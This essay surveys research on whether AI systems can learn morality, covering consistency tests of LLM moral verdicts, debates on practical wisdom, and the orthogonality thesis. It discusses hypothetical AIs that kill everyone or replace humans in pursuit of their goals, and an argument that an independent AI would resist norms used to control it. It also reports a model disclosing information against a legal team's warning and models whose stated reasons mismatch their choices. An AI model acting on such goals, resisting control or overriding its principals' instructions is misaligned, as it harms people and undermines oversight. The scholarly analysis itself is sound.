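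In the Future of Life Institute's *Peter Railton on Moral Learning and Metaethics in AI Systems* (2020), Railton argues that we can't reduce ethics in AI to sampling opinions, because we also use morality to criticise our opinions. He would rather have machines learn as children do. Children don't simply copy what an authority calls right. Young children will raise their hands before speaking if a substitute teacher tells them to, but if the teacher tells them to jab the next child with a pencil, they refuse and explain that it would hurt the other child.

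Steiner similarly suggests that an AI should learn the intuitions and dispositions behind our moral judgements, not just a list of rules. If we sent such an AI back to the 1700s, it might become an abolitionist. Learning dispositions is more promising than copying verdicts, since people's dispositions include a willingness to revise their verdicts. But many people in the 1700s had the same dispositions and never became abolitionists. We would also have to use our present moral judgements to decide which dispositions were worth learning.

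Some evidence suggests that language models absorb the way people talk. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) reports a search of several models' internal representations for directions that correspond to six kinds of moral concern, such as harm and fairness. The directions were related to one another in a way that reflected the statistics of the training text. They showed no sign of the grouping that a leading psychological theory predicts, although the test was too small to rule that grouping out.

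### Do models judge like cases alike?

We can detect some mistakes in a system's moral verdicts without knowing any moral facts. Two descriptions of the same action pick out the same non-moral base, so by supervenience the action must have the same moral status under both. If a system classifies an embezzlement as wrong under one description and not wrong under another, at least one verdict is false, whichever moral theory is true.

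Researchers have only gradually come to test models this way. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), they first tested whether models could predict people's moral judgements, and later how models handle exceptions to rules. Models soon became good at prediction without Delphi's special training. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) cites a 2023 study in which GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 scenarios correlated at 0.95 with people's ratings. It then questions how much this shows by changing a few words in each scenario to alter its meaning. A system that tracks moral facts has to respond to changes like these and ignore rewording that preserves the meaning.

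Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, compared several models with 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas and found the models more inclined than people to recommend doing nothing. In a second study, with 474 people, most of the models also showed a bias towards answering "no", which people didn't show. A model with this bias might answer "no" both when asked whether to report a colleague's misconduct and when asked whether to keep quiet about it, and so give opposite advice about the same choice. The results were similar for everyday dilemmas from Reddit. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*, explains that the researchers looked for the cause by comparing versions of one model, Llama 3.1. Both biases appeared in the version that developers had trained further for use as a chatbot,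 but not in the original.

Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' answers were highly sensitive even to whether the options were labelled "Case 1" and "Case 2" or "(A)" and "(B)".

In the largest of these studies, *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) rewrote 2,939 personal conflicts from Reddit in several ways and collected 129,156 judgements from four models about who was at fault. Trivial edits changed the verdict 7.5 per cent of the time, which is no more than we should expect from chance, since the models changed their verdicts in 4 to 13 per cent of cases when they judged the same text again. But retelling the story from another point of view changed the verdict 24.3 per cent of the time. If each conflict has only one correct verdict, the models must have been wrong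 at least 12 per cent of the time, on average, across the original and retold versions.

One might object that the way people tell a story is evidence about what they did, since a defensive narrator may well have something to hide. This could excuse some of the changes, but two reviewers checked 100 of the rewritten stories and agreed that all of them preserved the central conflict.

Two studies of newer models seem at first to contradict each other. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) gave five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, ten scenarios in two wordings each. Every model reached the same verdict for both wordings in at least nine of the ten scenarios. In *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 and eight other models, and found that paraphrasing a scenario could change how often Sonnet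 took a certain action by 99 percentage points. Eight of the nine models changed by more than 50 points on at least one scenario.

The difference probably comes from the cases, because a small influence is more likely to change a decision that is already close. Madur asked for verdicts on a small set of scenarios. Libert and colleagues placed models in three simulated jobs and gave them finely balanced decisions, such as whether to stop a chemical leak at once or wait for legal review as instructed. They used five paraphrases at each of five levels of seriousness and ran each combination 100 times.

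Libert and colleagues also designed the dilemmas so that both options were defensible. If both are permissible, a model can choose one today and the other tomorrow without being inconsistent. So these results don't show that the models made moral mistakes, though they do show that wording sometimes decided what a model did. The versions with a clearly better option are stronger evidence about whether models make such mistakes. In one of them, Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept disclosing details of a company's data policy after the legal team had warned that its documents contained errors and the customer had asked to read the policy online.

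The same experiment gives some grounds for optimism. As the stakes rose, most models either kept to one choice or moved steadily towards the other. Only five of the 27 combinations of model and scenario scored below 0.9 out of 1 on this measure. The models seem to respond to morally relevant features as well as irrelevant ones.

### Finding the right features

A system could be good at noticing morally relevant features but bad at weighing them. Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, asked eight models to list the morally relevant features of 1,000 short cases. When they added irrelevant details, emotional stories or unrelated conversations, the models listed a different number of features, but the content of the lists stayed much the same. This is encouraging, although they measured similarity with software that compares the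 meanings of texts, which may miss small differences that matter morally.

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, reach a similarly optimistic conclusion. An earlier study had marked models' answers to moral dilemmas against criteria written by philosophers, with disappointing results. Zhu and Lazar asked the models to write their own criteria for 100 of the dilemmas. The criteria from three leading models covered between 83.6 and 89.0 per cent of the philosophers' points, whereas the same models' ordinary answers had scored about 70 per cent. But a very small model, LLaMA 3.2 3B, covered 81.2 per cent. Zhu and Lazar conclude that even small models have a good deal of moral knowledge. Another possible explanation is that listing considerations is the easy part of moral reasoning. In any case, the philosophers' criteria are another set of human labels.

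In terms of weighted thresholds, the models may have learned roughly the right features but not stable weights for them. Training can make their verdicts more stable without making them more accurate, since a system that called every action wrong would also be consistent. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes a model whose verdicts changed in 14.3 per cent of difficult cases when the options appeared in a different order. Training reduced this to 6.6 per cent, but the share of cases in which the model sided with the narrator, whichever side of the conflict was narrating, only fell from 45.3 to 44.0 per cent. Showing the untrained model four arbitrary examples reduced the effect of order even further, to 4.3 per cent, but did not make the model any less partial to the narrator.

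### Can a machine learn practical wisdom?

In *Is AI Capable of Aristotelian Full Moral Virtue?*, Groff and Symons doubt that more training could give a machine what Aristotle called phronesis, or practical wisdom. They grant for the sake of argument that a machine could reach the moral level of a nice teenager, who has good habits but doesn't always know when to break a rule. A wise adult can also judge, for example, whether honesty or kindness matters more in a particular case where they conflict. Groff and Symons argue that no rule or generalisation from examples could replace this judgement, and that machine learning can give competing values only arbitrary weights.

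Supervenience makes this argument harder to defend, because if the wise adult's verdicts are correct, they form a table matching situations to verdicts, even if nobody could write it down. Groff and Symons therefore need to show that no system could learn enough of the table from examples, which is close to claiming that right actions are shapeless. Their point about weights is also doubtful. A system that fits a weighted threshold to examples does assign weights, and these are no more arbitrary than the verdicts in the examples. Groff and Symons could reply that wisdom is a power to judge, not a regular connection between situations and responses. That may show that a machine that gave all the right verdicts wouldn't be wise, but the machine would still be tracking moral facts.

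Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, draws a related distinction between conforming to morality and having a morality of one's own. For Lu, an AI would have its own morality only if it could derive moral principles, intend to act on them and revise them on reflection. Lu thinks that current language models don't meet these conditions but that future systems might, and compares this change to the one from Deep Blue to AlphaGo. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997 mainly by searching huge numbers of moves, whereas AlphaGo found Go strategies that professional players went on to study.

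We could test AlphaGo's strange moves by seeing who won, but ethics has no equivalent test. If an AI proposed a moral principle that nobody had thought of, we could check whether it was consistent and whether it seemed right to us on reflection. But if it still seemed wrong, we might not be able to tell whether the mistake was the AI's or ours. Railton hopes that AI will help correct our moral views, as it may correct our views in medicine, and accepts that such systems won't always agree with us.

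### Knowing what is right and acting on it

A system could track moral facts perfectly and still not be motivated by them. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) replies to Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon, who argue that a superintelligent AI would be able to reason about ethics and so would see that a destructive goal was wrong. Häggström considers an AI whose only goal is to win at Go. It might work out that killing everyone would break the Ten Commandments or reduce the amount of pleasure in the world, and do it anyway because neither fact has any bearing on Go. If it evaluated whether some other goal would be better, it would use its present goal to decide.

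Häggström thinks that moral knowledge would change an AI's behaviour only if three claims were all true: there is an objectively true morality, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn it, and any such agent who knows it will act on it. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". The supervenience debate bears on what moral facts are and how anyone could learn them, but it gives us no reason to accept the third claim, which realists such as Railton don't need. Even if all three claims were true, the result might be bad for us. If the true morality required only that we maximise pleasure, a superintelligent AI might replace human beings with something that produced pleasure more efficiently.

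Expressivists would describe the Go player differently. On their view, judging an action wrong involves being against it, so an AI that can predict which actions people will call wrong, but is indifferent to those actions, hasn't made a moral judgement. This removes the gap between moral judgement and motivation, but the AI would be just as dangerous because it would behave in the same way.

*Against Coercion* (Sekatskaya 2026) considers the hope that an AI would come to share our values, either because it discovered the same moral truths or because evolution tends to produce similar moralities. Sekatskaya thinks this is possible, but not if we try to control the AI by force, because an independent agent wouldn't willingly follow norms that we were using to suppress it. This prediction about future systems assumes that they would care about their independence.

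The reasons current models give don't always match the choices they make. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) compares models' answers with the stages of moral development that the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg described, from avoiding punishment up to following universal principles. Some models justified lower-stage choices with reasons typical of higher stages. A model's ability to explain why an action is wrong is therefore poor evidence that it will avoid the action.
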